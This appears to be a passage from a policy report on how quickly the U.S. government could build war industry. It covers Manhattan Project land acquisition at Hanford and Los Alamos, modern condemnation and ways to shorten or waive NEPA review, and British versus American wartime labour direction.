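The Hanford land cost almost exactly what the Army had expected, though the jury awards may have been generous by the Army's standards. *Basic Data on Land Acquisition, Hanford Engineer Works*, a May 1943 data sheet, put the original estimate at about $5.15 million. At the end of 1946, the Manhattan District expected to pay about $5.14 million, not counting administration or leases.

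The appraisals were again in dispute. A local man who handled some of the claims told Sanger (1995), in *Working on the Bomb*, that outsiders from Montana and elsewhere had undervalued the orchards because they did not understand fruit. The Army's list of appraisers includes men from Montana, Wyoming and Idaho, but also many from Washington. Two local real estate men rechecked 140 tracts and arrived at a total 2.8 percent below the original, but the Army was paying them, so their check does not settle the matter.

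The trials had a much clearer effect on settlements. Before the first trial opened in October 1943, the Army was settling about 108 tracts a month. Over the next six months it settled fewer than seven a month, as owners waited to see what juries would award. Settlements recovered to about 75 a month after the War and Justice departments agreed in April 1944 to offer up to 20 percent above the highest appraisal for farmland. They slowed again after Norman Littell, the Justice Department's head of land cases, attacked the Army's appraisals in court in October 1944 and asked the judge to stop scheduling trials for the time being.

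Owners who refused an offer could wait a long time for any money. By March 1944, according to the War Department's *Hanford Engineer Works, Washington*, the government had paid in full for 683 tracts it bought directly, but had made partial payments on only 226 of about 1,200 condemned tracts. The court insisted on completely clear titles before releasing money, and debts owed by the local irrigation districts had complicated many claims. There were still 237 open cases at the end of 1946.

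The appraisals did not cover the losses of people who used the land without owning it. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II along the Columbia River* describes how four tribes had camped, hunted and fished along this part of the river. The Yakama had also spent winters there. The Army classified the previous owners as private parties, the state, counties, irrigation districts, railroads and the federal government. None of these categories covered a fishing place or wintering ground that a tribe used by custom or treaty, and closing the site ended access whether or not a tribe held title.

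#### Los Alamos

Los Alamos was the easiest of the three sites to acquire because the Forest Service already managed most of it. In a memorandum of November 25, 1942, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, the Army requested about 54,000 acres for a "demolition range." All but 8,900 acres were public land. The Army estimated the total cost at $440,000.

The largest private owner was the Los Alamos Ranch School, a boarding school for boys. It learned of the decision in early December and closed on February 8, 1943, after its final class finished the year's curriculum early. According to *Ranch School closes, "Buck Rogers Project" begins*, the Army had started digging by then because J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, worried that waiting for the students would delay the bomb's design.

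The formal transfer of the public land came later, when scientists were already arriving. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Secretary of War Henry Stimson wrote to the Secretary of Agriculture on March 22 asking for about 45,000 acres of Forest Service land, and received permission 17 days later. The transfer did not require a court, an appraisal or a jury.

The homesteaders had much less influence than the school or the Forest Service. José Montoya lost his family's land and took a job constructing a building for the laboratory. His widow told High Country News, in *Homesteaders sue over ancestral land*, that he had always believed the government would return the land. More than 50 years after the evictions, about 200 former residents and descendants sued the Energy Department, arguing the Army had illegally evicted 34 Hispanic families. In 2004 Congress created a $10 million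 compensation fund for the homesteaders and their heirs.

### What the disputes delayed

Almost all of these disputes delayed payment rather than construction. At Oak Ridge, the Army had possession before it had appraised most of the farms. At Hanford, it took possession late because the builders did not yet need the land. The House inquiry, the jury trials and Littell's attack all came after the Army controlled the main construction areas.

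The most serious threat to the schedule was political. At a cabinet meeting on June 17, 1943, President Roosevelt, worried about food shortages, asked whether the plutonium plant could move somewhere else. Groves told Stimson that no other site in the country was as suitable, and Stimson reassured the president the same day. Moving the plant might have delayed it by months. Officials could probably have reduced this risk by paying owners faster and telling them sooner when they had to leave.

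The Army could have afforded to pay more. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and land at all three sites cost less than half a percent of that. Paying every owner at Oak Ridge twice the original appraisal would have added about $1.7 million to the final bill. But the Army's negotiators had no authority to bargain, and the law did not let them cover moving costs. Those rules saved little money and caused much of the hostility, in a project where time was worth far more than land.

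### Taking land today

The Declaration of Taking Act is still in force, so a federal agency that has the authority to condemn land and the money to pay for it can obtain title on the day it files. Congress extended the land provisions of the Second War Powers Act in 1945 and 1946, then let them expire. Military departments still have a narrower power derived from a 1917 law, the first in a series of military land laws listed in *United States v. Black*. In war, or when war is imminent, they can occupy land as soon as they file a petition. The permitted purposes include plants for making explosives and other munitions.

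Before using these powers, a military department generally needs specific authorization from Congress to acquire the land, except for small purchases. A 1970 relocation law also requires agencies to help with moving costs, which addresses one of the main complaints from Oak Ridge, and to give occupants at least 90 days' written notice where practicable. A peacetime project is unlikely to match the 39 days between the Oak Ridge possession order and the first deadline to leave.

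If Congress has already authorized and funded a site, the government could probably take possession within several months. Settling the price can take much longer. Some Texas border fence cases filed in 2008 were still open a decade later. As in the 1940s, a dispute over price need not stop construction once the government has possession. A challenge to the agency's authority is a greater risk to construction because it can affect possession.

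Using land that the government already owns avoids most of these problems. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to find federal sites that private companies could lease for AI data centers. That July the Trump administration's Energy Department selected four of its own sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Paducah in Kentucky, Savannah River in South Carolina, and Oak Ridge, which sits on land that the Army condemned in 1942.

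Former nuclear sites already have security, open space and often strong connections to the electric grid. Using them also avoids the accusation that the government is taking private land for a company. Wartime secrecy led to false rumors that the Army was taking farms at Hanford for the chemical company DuPont, which was only the Army's contractor. A similar accusation would be largely true if the government condemned farms today and leased them to an AI company.

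Safety is another reason to build weapons plants on existing federal land. Explosives factories need wide empty areas around them so that an accident in one building does not destroy the next or kill people living nearby. The Army's ammunition plants, including Holston in Tennessee and Radford in Virginia, both run by contractors, already have such areas, so a new production line that fits inside one of them does not displace any farmers.

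Federal land has disadvantages. The best available federal site may be far from workers or suppliers, and former nuclear sites may need cleaning up. Companies also have to negotiate leases, and lenders may hesitate to finance a building on land the borrower doesn't own. Granting a lease is a federal decision, so it can require an environmental review even when nobody has to move.

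## Shortening or waiving environmental review

The Army chose the Hanford site in January 1943 and started building that spring, without having to study what a plutonium plant would do to the Columbia River. No federal law required such a study. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which does, dates from 1970. (The government is still cleaning up Hanford, which is a fair argument for having the law.)

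Builders today can avoid an ordinary environmental review in three ways: emergency procedures that replace parts of it, national-security exemptions in particular laws, and outright waivers.

### How an ordinary review works

NEPA covers decisions by federal agencies. It applies to a private factory only when the factory needs something from the federal government, such as a wetlands permit, a lease on federal land or a large grant. The agency must study the environmental effects of its decision and tell the public about them, but it can still approve a harmful project.

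Agencies handle most decisions through a *categorical exclusion*, which covers types of action that normally have no significant effect. If the effects are uncertain, the agency writes a fairly short *environmental assessment*. If they are likely to be significant, as with a large explosives plant on open land, it prepares an *environmental impact statement*:

1. The agency announces the study and asks the public what it should cover.
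2. It publishes a draft that compares the project with alternatives.
3. The public comments on the draft, usually for at least 45 days.
4. The agency publishes a final statement that responds to the comments.
5. It waits, usually for 30 days, and then signs its decision.

These steps took 4.5 years on average, and a quarter of reviews took more than six years, according to figures cited by TechInformed from the White House Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees how agencies apply NEPA. Most of those reviews began before 2023, when Congress set limits of two years for impact statements and one year for assessments. Reviews of new projects may therefore be faster, though agencies can extend the limits.

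### What lawsuits add

Once an agency approves a project, opponents can sue, arguing that the review left something out. Until December 2026 they usually had six years to do so. A judge who agreed could cancel the approval or stop construction while the agency corrected the review.

Agencies usually win these cases, but the litigation can delay projects for years. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) cites a study of 387 appeals court decisions from 2013 to 2022 by the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors faster permitting. Agencies won 71 percent of the challenges to energy projects, yet litigation delayed those projects by an average of 3.9 years. Cases that reach an appeals court probably take longer than most.

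A study by Resources for the Future, another research group, suggests a smaller delay. It found that nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects with full impact statements faced lawsuits. The challenged projects took 53 months to start operating, compared with 38 for the others. Lawsuits may not explain the whole 15-month difference, since opponents are more likely to sue over difficult sites.

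The Supreme Court made these cases harder to win in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. An appeals court had rejected the environmental review of a planned railway to carry crude oil out of Utah, partly because the review included too little analysis of extra drilling at one end of the route and extra refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. The environmental lawyer Bookbinder (2026) writes in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a memo on later legislation, that, under the decision, the review did not have to cover those effects and courts owe agencies "substantial deference" on what to study and how thoroughly.

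By the same reasoning, a review of a rocket fuel plant would probably not have to cover a separate factory that uses the fuel. But the Supreme Court's ruling came almost three and a half years after the federal railway regulator approved the line.

Congress went further in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2026. Joule Post describes the act's main changes to NEPA lawsuits.

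| Rule | Before | Under the new law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to sue | Usually six years | 150 days |
| Who can sue | Anyone the decision injures | People who raised the issue in public comments and allege direct harm |
| If the court finds a flaw | It can cancel the approval or halt construction | The agency corrects the review while the project continues |
| Preliminary injunction for a NEPA violation alone | Available | Not available |

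Most of these changes took effect immediately. *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) reports that the law also puts new limits on the scope and length of reviews. Agencies, however, have until June 2027 to rewrite their procedures.

The new law gives ordinary projects much of the protection from lawsuits that once required a special waiver. Lenders should benefit too, because they will know within five months of an approval whether anyone has sued under NEPA. Bookbinder argues that agencies will put minimal effort into reviews if a bad one can't stop a project. He seems right about the incentives, although he concedes that courts had already become reluctant to cancel permits over flawed reviews. The law also sends cases directly to appeals courts, but lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* warned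 that this might not always be faster.

### Emergency procedures

For decades, an agency that could not wait for an impact statement could ask the Council on Environmental Quality to approve "alternative arrangements." The rule, *40 C.F.R. § 1506.11* (2024), limited these arrangements to actions needed to control "the immediate impacts of the emergency." The agency still had to comply with NEPA, but it could do a shorter study or finish some of the review after the project began.

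The Council on Environmental Quality's *Alternative Arrangements for Emergency Actions with Significant Effects* (2025) lists 49 arrangements from 1980 to mid-2025. Most concern fires, floods, pests, failing dams and similar dangers, and none is for a weapons factory. The closest is the earliest, from September 1980, when General Motors was threatening to build a plant outside Detroit unless the city cleared a site by the following May. Detroit wanted to use federally guaranteed loans to start acquiring the land and moving people out. The council approved an alternative arrangement two days after receiving the request, and a federal court upheld it.

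The council answered most requests within two weeks. One exception involved extra military flights from Westover Air Force Base in Massachusetts before the Gulf War. According to the list, that case began on November 21, 1990, and the council gave its approval on March 19, 1991, after the fighting had ended. The approval required an environmental assessment within 30 days and a month of public comment.

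The legal basis for these arrangements changed in 2025. President Trump revoked the 1977 order that the Council on Environmental Quality had relied on to issue binding rules. In *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), the council then removed all its NEPA regulations, including the emergency rule, effective April 11. It finalized the removal in January 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, each agency's own procedures are now the main working rules.

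Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025. On April 23 the Interior Department asked the council to approve special arrangements for energy projects, and the council agreed the same day. Mondaq's *Department of the Interior to Adopt Expedited NEPA Permitting Procedures* identifies the department's own existing emergency rule as the basis for these arrangements.

The Department of the Interior (2025) set a target of about 14 days for environmental assessments, which normally take up to a year, and about 28 days for environmental impact statements, which typically take two years. The department saves much of the time on impact statements by skipping the published draft, public comments on it, and the wait before the final decision. Tribes and state officials get seven days to comment on effects on historic sites. For endangered species, the department can notify the Fish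 and Wildlife Service and then make its decision.

The procedures cover uranium and critical minerals as well as oil, gas and coal. They leave out wind and solar power, which makes it harder to believe that an urgent energy shortage was the only motive. Unlike most earlier arrangements, they apply to a whole class of projects, many of which would operate for decades. The department did not ask for public comment on the procedures, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. A coalition of states challenged the emergency declaration in court on May 9, 2025.

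### A mine approved in 11 days

The first project approved under the 14-day process was the Velvet-Wood uranium and vanadium mine in Utah. Its timeline shows that a fast federal review can be only a small part of a project's total wait.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Anfield Energy files its plan with the state and federal governments |
| May 12, 2025 | The Interior Department announces an emergency review |
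| May 23, 2025 | The department approves the mine |
| Autumn 2025 | Utah issues the final construction permit |
| November 6, 2025 | Anfield breaks ground |
| 2026 | Earliest expected production |

The mine was unusually well suited to a quick review. It had operated until 1984, and reopening it would disturb only about three acres of new surface land. According to World Nuclear News' *Utah uranium project fast-tracked under US emergency procedures*, the department had also been in possession of the company's plan for a year.

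Construction started five and a half months after the federal approval, and only weeks after Utah issued its last permit. Crews still had to pump out water, put up surface buildings and dig a new sloping tunnel, according to World Nuclear News' *Construction set to start at Velvet-Wood project*. The company also had to get its mill ready to process the ore. At the groundbreaking, the company still hoped to start production in 2026, World Nuclear News' *Anfield breaks ground at Utah uranium mine* reported.

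An ordinary assessment might have taken a year, so the emergency procedure could have saved most of that. It saved less if the company would have been waiting for Utah's permit anyway.

### National-security exemptions

Several environmental laws include exemptions for defense or national security. Each has its own conditions, and an exemption from one law leaves the others in force.

| Law | Who decides | Main condition or limit |
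| --- | --- | --- |
| Endangered Species Act | A committee of senior officials | It must grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security |
| Clean Air Act rules on hazardous pollutants | The president | Two years at a time, if the technology to comply is unavailable and national security requires it |
| Marine Mammal Protection Act | The Secretary of Defense | Two years at a time, for actions necessary for national defense |
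| Coastal Zone Management Act | The president | Available only after a court has ruled against a federal activity |

NEPA has no general exemption of this kind, but an agency can keep classified parts of a review secret. When the United States flew nuclear material out of Libya in 2004, the council accepted an existing classified analysis of a similar operation as part of the emergency arrangements.

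The Navy used both an exemption and emergency procedures in the dispute that became *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. A federal judge in California had restricted the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises because the sonar could harm whales and other marine mammals and the Navy had not prepared an environmental impact statement. On January 15, 2008, President George W. Bush exempted the exercises from the Coastal Zone Management Act. The same day, the Council on Environmental Quality approved alternative arrangements under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), less than a week after the Navy asked for them.

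The lower courts left the restrictions in place. The appeals court doubted that the emergency rule applied, because it read the rule to cover sudden events rather than the consequences of losing a lawsuit. In November 2008 the Supreme Court lifted the two restrictions that the Navy was still contesting. It held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. It also gave great weight to senior officers' judgment that the Navy needed realistic training.

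The Supreme Court did not decide whether the emergency arrangements were lawful. That leaves a difficulty for a peacetime weapons buildout, because a government that has watched a rival rearm for years may urgently need new factories, but the need is hardly sudden. The new limits on injunctions make this difficulty less important under NEPA, since opponents can no longer halt a project while their case is pending just by showing a NEPA violation.

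### Waivers for the border wall

Congress has granted its broadest power to waive environmental review for barriers on the Mexican border. In 1996 it let the Attorney General waive NEPA and the Endangered Species Act to speed up construction. A 2005 amendment gave the Secretary of Homeland Security "sole discretion" to waive "all legal requirements" that would prevent barriers from going up quickly. A waiver takes effect when the secretary publishes it in the Federal Register, so the legal delay can last only days.

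Opponents have 60 days to sue and can claim only that the waiver violates the Constitution. A district court hears the case, and the losing side can appeal only by asking the Supreme Court to review it. By October 2023 secretaries had used the power more than 30 times, and every constitutional challenge had failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Barriers Along the U.S. Border* (2023).

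One of those waivers, issued in January 2018, set aside 25 laws along a 20-mile stretch of New Mexico. Environmental groups argued that it exceeded the secretary's authority. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Nielsen* (2019), Ketanji Brown Jackson, then a judge on the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, held that the law did not let her consider that argument because it was not a constitutional one.

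These waivers removed almost every legal obstacle environmental groups could use, but construction still happened in bursts. The government built several hundred miles of new barriers between 2005 and 2011, bringing the total to about 650 miles. By January 2021 the total was 701 miles. The first Trump administration had built more than 450 miles, but most of that replaced older barriers.

Acquiring land was a large part of the difficulty in Texas because most of the riverbank is private. Farther west, the federal government already controlled a strip along much of the border. A waiver can't remove the constitutional right to compensation, so officials still had to buy or condemn hundreds of tracts, which led to the decade-long Texas fence cases.

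The waivers also depended on funding and on whether the president wanted to build. The Biden administration largely stopped construction in 2021 and rescinded a waiver covering two Texas counties in 2023. That October, it waived requirements under 26 federal laws for 20 miles of border barrier elsewhere in Texas, because Congress had appropriated money in 2019 that could be spent only on barriers. Officials had signed the contract two days before the funds expired.

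The Defense Production Act has no comparable waiver, so Congress would have to pass one for weapons plants. After the December 2026 law, a waiver would add less protection from lawsuits than it would have a year earlier, but it could still remove the review itself and requirements in other laws.

### Data centers and their power plants

Recent presidents have tried to speed up AI data centers through executive orders and agency rules, without a waiver law. The Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) reproduces Trump's order of July 23, 2025. It covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts for AI, and large projects to make or install the things they depend on, including chips, transformers, gas turbines and power lines. The order does several things:

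- It directs agencies to find existing categorical exclusions that could cover these projects within 10 days, and the council to help create new ones.
- It presumes that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not by itself trigger NEPA. A Title III award for a third of a transformer factory could qualify.
- It tells agencies to study the effects of common construction activities on endangered species once, for the next 10 years, instead of starting again for each site.
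- It directs the Secretary of Defense to identify land on military bases that companies could lease.

The president can sign such an order in a day, but agencies still have to carry it out under existing laws. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond warned in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development* that many parts of the order would require new regulations, a slow process likely to bring lawsuits.

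A year later the Environmental Protection Agency was still working on the changes. On July 27, 2026, it issued guidance stating that federal acid rain rules do not apply to power plants not connected to the public grid, such as a gas plant serving a single data center. Other changes were still proposals in mid-October, according to *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift* (Jones, 2026).

The Interior Department approved the first data center on federal land, in Nevada, by relying on an environmental review written for a solar power project. In September 2026 the department's own appeals board suspended the approval, finding that environmental groups were likely to prove a NEPA violation, according to Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada*. A new assessment might have taken months, but it would have made the developer's permit much less vulnerable to challenge.

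Federal reforms do even less for the many data centers on private land, which mainly need state and local permits. *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) reports that voters approved more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict data centers in November 2026, including at least 17 outright bans. In the first half of the year, community opposition helped block or delay at least 106 data centers worth about $198 billion. The December law weakens some state powers, such as blocking projects over water quality, but leaves most zoning decisions to state and local governments.

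A weapons plant on an Army base would largely escape local zoning. It would still generally need state air permits, because the Clean Air Act requires federal facilities to follow state pollution rules. The president can exempt a federal facility from many of those rules for a year at a time if the country's "paramount interest" requires it. A private forge in the next county that supplies the plant gets neither advantage. It may need a new air permit to add a furnace, even if its orders carry a priority rating.

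### How much time a faster review saves

Environmental review delays projects, but the delay often overlaps with others. A company can apply for a grid connection, arrange a loan and order machinery while an agency studies the site. Shortening the review saves time only if the project would otherwise be waiting for the review to finish.

Power projects completed between 2018 and 2024 took a median of about 4.5 years from requesting a grid connection to operating, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures cited by Joule Post. In the mid-Atlantic region, some waits exceeded eight years. These figures are for power plants and include construction time, so they are only a rough guide to how long a factory would wait for electricity.

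Suppose a rocket fuel plant needs a two-year review followed by 30 months of construction. It applies for a grid connection on the day the review starts and gets power 54 months later. It could have its own generators running by month 36.

| Option | Plant complete | Power available | Production can start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary review, grid power | Month 54 | Month 54 | Month 54 |
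| 28-day review, grid power | Month 31 | Month 54 | Month 54 |
| Ordinary review, own generators | Month 54 | Month 36 | Month 54 |
| 28-day review, own generators | Month 31 | Month 36 | Month 36 |

Neither cutting the review to 28 days nor buying generators saves time by itself, but doing both saves 18 months. Machine tools or financing can hold up a project in the same way, so estimates of the delay caused by NEPA are hard to apply to a particular factory. Generators can also be slow to arrive, and buyers of large gas turbines have recently faced waits of several years.

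Review and financing are hard to separate because a lender may refuse to release money until the agency has approved the project and the time for lawsuits has passed. A slow review can therefore also delay construction and equipment orders. But a finished permit does not help a company that has no customer for its output.

The evidence of long delays is strongest for pipelines, power lines and other large projects that need full impact statements. A new explosives plant on undeveloped federal land could face similar delays. A new production line inside an existing ammunition plant might need only an environmental assessment or a categorical exclusion, and private suppliers expanding on their own land may not need a NEPA review.

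The government could prepare impact statements for the largest sites before an emergency, with the statement for each ammunition plant covering several possible expansions. Officials would have to update the statements as plans changed, but most of the study and public comment would be complete by the time funding arrived.

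## Directing workers to war industry

The War Production Board could order Allis-Chalmers to move machinists onto work for the atomic bomb, but it could not give orders to the machinists themselves, who were free to quit. Britain's government had held the power to direct workers since May 1940, but Congress never gave that power to any American agency. Comparing the two countries gives only a rough test of how much compulsion helps, because Britain was under direct attack and ran out of spare workers much sooner.

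### Britain's power to direct anyone

Winston Churchill became Britain's prime minister on May 10, 1940, the day Germany attacked in the west. He made Ernest Bevin, the country's best-known union leader, Minister of Labour. Bevin's first plan relied on training and on hiring through the government's employment exchanges, without compulsion. Neville Chamberlain, the previous prime minister, proposed that the government be able to order anyone over 16 to do any work.

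Parker (1957) records in *Manpower*, the official history, that the War Cabinet preferred Chamberlain's version. On May 22 the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act passed both houses of Parliament in about three hours. The same day, the government used the Act to issue Defence Regulation 58A, which let Bevin direct anyone in the United Kingdom to perform any service they were capable of, on terms he set.

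Bevin therefore had the legal power only 12 days after the German attack, but he then hardly used it. In the 14 months to the end of July 1941, his officials directed only 2,943 people. He would not approve a direction unless the job paid a negotiated wage and the worker would have decent food and lodging. He also believed resentful workers would produce less.

Factories were not ready for large numbers of new workers in 1940. Hancock and Gowing's *Manpower*, a chapter with the same title in another official history, argues that moving millions of untrained people around the country that year would have achieved nothing. Plants were short of machine tools, some metals and, above all, skilled workers. Officials estimated that the country needed at least 130,000 toolmakers and machine setters and had at most 90,000. Some new factories could not start work, or even train beginners, without a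 core of skilled men.

The main remedy was *dilution*, dividing skilled jobs into simpler tasks so that three skilled men with helpers could do the work of four. By August 1940, Bevin had appointed about 200 inspectors to find factories that were wasting skilled workers. Firms resisted giving up these workers because they had their own contracts to finish.

Bevin's first restriction on changing jobs, in June 1940, covered only hiring. Engineering and building firms had to recruit through an employment exchange or an approved union. Workers evaded this by getting themselves dismissed. One magneto factory in Coventry was losing between a third and two thirds as many workers each week as it hired. In the autumn, skilled workers also began leaving London and Coventry to escape the bombing.

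### The bargain in an Essential Work Order

The government issued the first Essential Work Order in March 1941. It applied to workplaces that the Ministry of Labour had registered, and it restricted employers as well as workers.

| | Worker | Employer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ending the job | Needs official permission and must give a week's notice | Needs official permission, except for serious misconduct, and must give a week's notice |
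| Pay | Gets a guaranteed wage if available and willing to do other reasonable work | Must pay it even when there is no work |
| Conditions | Must attend regularly, and can receive an official order to do so | Must meet recognized standards of pay and make suitable welfare arrangements |
| Disagreements | Can appeal to a local board | Can appeal to the same board |

The docks show why some workers wanted such an order. Dockers had traditionally gathered twice a day and gone home unpaid if no employer chose them. Under a related order of September 1941, a docker who attended 11 of these calls a week received pay even when there was no ship to unload. In return he had to accept any suitable work, at another port if necessary.

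The guaranteed wage caused arguments about who should pay when work stopped. If bombs closed a factory, the employer had to pay its workers for a week and could then usually get permission to dismiss them. If an illegal strike left other workers idle, the employer at first had to keep paying them. A change in March 1942 let the employer suspend the guarantee after four days' notice, but the workers, no longer guaranteed pay, could then leave without permission.

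Some on the left disliked the whole arrangement. Labour Monthly's *The Scaffolding of Servitude* (1941) denied that the guaranteed week was the real purpose of the orders. The magazine was right that the government mainly wanted to keep workers in place, but the limits on dismissal also helped workers. One member of Parliament said in May 1942 that employers, particularly in mining, were victimizing far fewer workers (Hansard, 1942).

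By December 1943 the orders covered 63,400 workplaces and 8.6 million people, about half the civilian workforce. A year after Germany's surrender, an estimated 2.9 million people were still under them (Hansard, 1946).

From 1941 to 1945, officials granted 5.5 million of the 6.9 million requests for permission to leave, or 79 percent, though some workers presumably never asked because they expected a refusal. For most who asked, the order worked more like a waiting period and an interview than a ban, and it gave officials a chance to send them somewhere useful.

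### Registering men and conscripting women

In March 1941 the government also began requiring people to register for work by age group. Officials interviewed those who seemed available and suggested more important jobs. Nearly 1.27 million men registered in 1941, but by March 1942 officials had found only about 20,000 they could move, because most were already doing useful work.

Women were the larger reserve, but registration and appeals for volunteers left the women's military services far short of recruits. In December 1941 Parliament passed the National Service (No. 2) Act, which made unmarried women and childless widows aged 20 to 30 liable to conscription. They could choose between the military services, civil defense and industry. An order the next month required most women of the same ages to find jobs through an employment exchange or approved agency.

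Officials treated most married women with households as "immobile," meaning they could take only local jobs. A factory in a crowded city therefore needed young single women from elsewhere, and older women in the places they left often took over their jobs. The ministry's map marked areas with spare labor in green and those with the worst shortages in scarlet. But the supply departments kept placing contracts with firms they knew in the scarlet areas, especially in the Midlands and the North West. Parker argues that choosing locations with more attention to labor might have avoided many of the transfers.

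### Directions, prosecutions and an unenforceable strike ban

Officials had issued 1,086,698 directions by the end of June 1945, not counting conscripts to the coal mines or women called up under the National Service Acts. Of these, 762,041 sent men to building and civil engineering, often to airfields and camps in remote places. Many builders probably received several directions as they moved from one site to the next. Officials issued about 325,000 directions for all other industries in five years, including 87,613 to women.

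Prosecutions for leaving a job started slowly. Bevin told Parliament that his ministry had prosecuted only seven people for leaving without permission by the end of 1941, according to Hansard (1942). Cases of all kinds then rose quickly. Hansard (1943) shows that by the end of 1942 the ministry had prosecuted 8,454 workers and 68 employers under its various rules, and courts had jailed 764 of the workers. No complete count for the war survives. A minister said that figures for the Essential Work Orders were no longer available, according to Hansard (1966).

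The government had banned strikes in July 1940 and sent unresolved disputes to binding arbitration. The ban proved hard to enforce in January 1942, when miners at Betteshanger colliery in Kent struck over pay for working a difficult coal face. The government summoned all 1,050 underground workers to court. Magistrates jailed three union officials and fined everyone else. The company soon agreed to most of what the strikers wanted, and the Home Secretary had the officials released. By May only nine men had paid their fines. The magistrates could have had the others arrested, but the prisons did not have enough room and the country needed the coal.

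The strike ban led to 109 prosecutions involving 6,281 workers, but disputes rose from 922 in 1940 to 2,194 in 1944. Parker doubts that there would have been many more disputes if strikes had remained legal.

### The War Manpower Commission

President Roosevelt created the War Manpower Commission by executive order on April 18, 1942, and chose Paul McNutt, a former governor of Indiana, to run it. The commission set policy for other agencies but could not order anyone to take a job. It relied on indirect controls, most of which applied to employers.

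The government's strongest pressure on individual men was the military draft. A man could get a deferment for doing essential work, and he risked losing it if he left the job. In early 1943 McNutt listed jobs, such as bartending, whose holders could now be drafted even if they had children. The threat of the draft had no effect on women, older men or anyone the Army had already rejected. Britain used the same threat at times. During a strike by engineering apprentices in 1941, Bevin's ministry ordered 1,100 of them to report for military medical examinations.

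Local plans also required a worker leaving an essential job to get a *statement of availability* before another employer could hire him. He was entitled to one if, for example, his employer had laid him off or was not using his skills. Without one, he usually had to wait 60 days before taking another job. Unlike the British rule, which stopped a worker from leaving, the American rule restricted his next employer, so he could still quit if he was willing to go without pay for two months.

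In February 1943 Roosevelt ordered a minimum 48-hour week in areas short of labor. A plant that moved 1,000 workers from a 40-hour week to 48 hours could get as much work as if it had hired 200 more people. Workers earned time and a half for the extra eight hours, so a 20 percent increase in hours raised the wage bill by 30 percent. The higher pay made the longer week easier for workers to accept.

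The commission's most ambitious effort was the West Coast plan of September 1943. Aircraft plants and shipyards around Seattle, Los Angeles and other coastal cities were competing for the same workers, and many of those they hired soon left. Under the plan, committees ranked local production by urgency and tried to keep new contracts out of crowded areas. They also set *employment ceilings*, which limited how many people a plant could employ. A less urgent plant at its ceiling could not add workers, and the public employment service sent job seekers to more urgent plants first. The ceilings could not force anyone to take a job at a more urgent plant. The commission extended similar controls across the country in 1944.

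Roosevelt asked for a national service law in January 1944 and again in January 1945. Unions and the main business organizations opposed it. The House passed a bill in February 1945, and the Senate passed a weaker one in March. The Senate rejected the final compromise by 46 votes to 29 on April 3, five weeks before Germany surrendered.

### How the results compare

The table combines Parker's figures with American government statistics. The strike rates are approximate because the British workforce figures include farmers and the self-employed, while the American ones cover only employees outside farming.

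| | Britain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers leaving by choice, 1943 | About 15 per 100 under the orders, with permission | About 60 per 100 in manufacturing |
| Days lost to strikes per 100 workers, 1943 | About 11 | About 32 |
| Days lost to strikes per 100 workers, 1944 | About 22 | About 21 |
| Growth in the number of women in the workforce | 42 percent, 1939–43 | About 37 percent, 1940–44 |

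The British controls seem to have made the most difference to how often workers changed jobs. The British figure leaves out people who left illegally, and it includes railways and mines, where workers tended to stay longer, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of four to one.

American unions had promised not to strike, but they kept their right to do so. In 1943, coal strikes that led the government to seize the mines made the American strike rate much higher than Britain's. In 1944 the two countries' rates were about equal, even though striking was a crime in Britain. Mining and quarrying accounted for two thirds of the days Britain lost to strikes that year.

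The growth in women's employment was similar, although only Britain conscripted women. The British figures leave out domestic servants in private homes, so a maid who moved to a shell factory counts as a new worker. That probably makes the British increase look larger than it was.

Both countries placed contracts where experienced firms already were, and then had to find workers and housing in cities that were short of both.

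### What compulsion added to wages and patriotism

Parker thinks the power to direct workers was useful mainly as a threat. Most people accepted the job an official suggested, often because they knew he could insist. This makes the effect of compulsion hard to measure, since the number of directions leaves out everyone who agreed in order to avoid one.

Parker defends Bevin's slow start, arguing that workers sent to bad lodgings would soon have worked less. But he concedes that the government could have conscripted women some months earlier and controlled their hiring about a year earlier. Bevin already had the power to control hiring, but conscripting women required a new act of Parliament, which Churchill and other ministers at first opposed.

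Britain mobilized a larger share of its people. Hancock and Gowing estimate that 49 percent of its workforce was doing government work of some kind by July 1941, compared with at most 40 percent of the American workforce in the armed forces and civilian war jobs in mid-1944. They warn that the two figures are not strictly comparable. Compulsion of civilian workers explains little of the British figure, because by July 1941 officials had issued fewer than 3,000 directions and the Essential Work Orders were only a few months old. The military draft, falling unemployment, cuts in civilian production and fear of defeat accounted for most of the mobilization.

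Pay also helped. British men's average weekly earnings rose 80 percent between October 1938 and July 1944, partly because they worked longer hours, while the official cost-of-living index rose just under 30 percent. Later economic historians have generally put less weight on labor controls than wartime officials did. Mark Harrison compared the main war economies and found that how far each country could mobilize depended mostly on its size and wealth. Rockoff's emphasis on financial incentives fits the American case well, since the United States became the war's largest arms producer without conscripting civilian labor.

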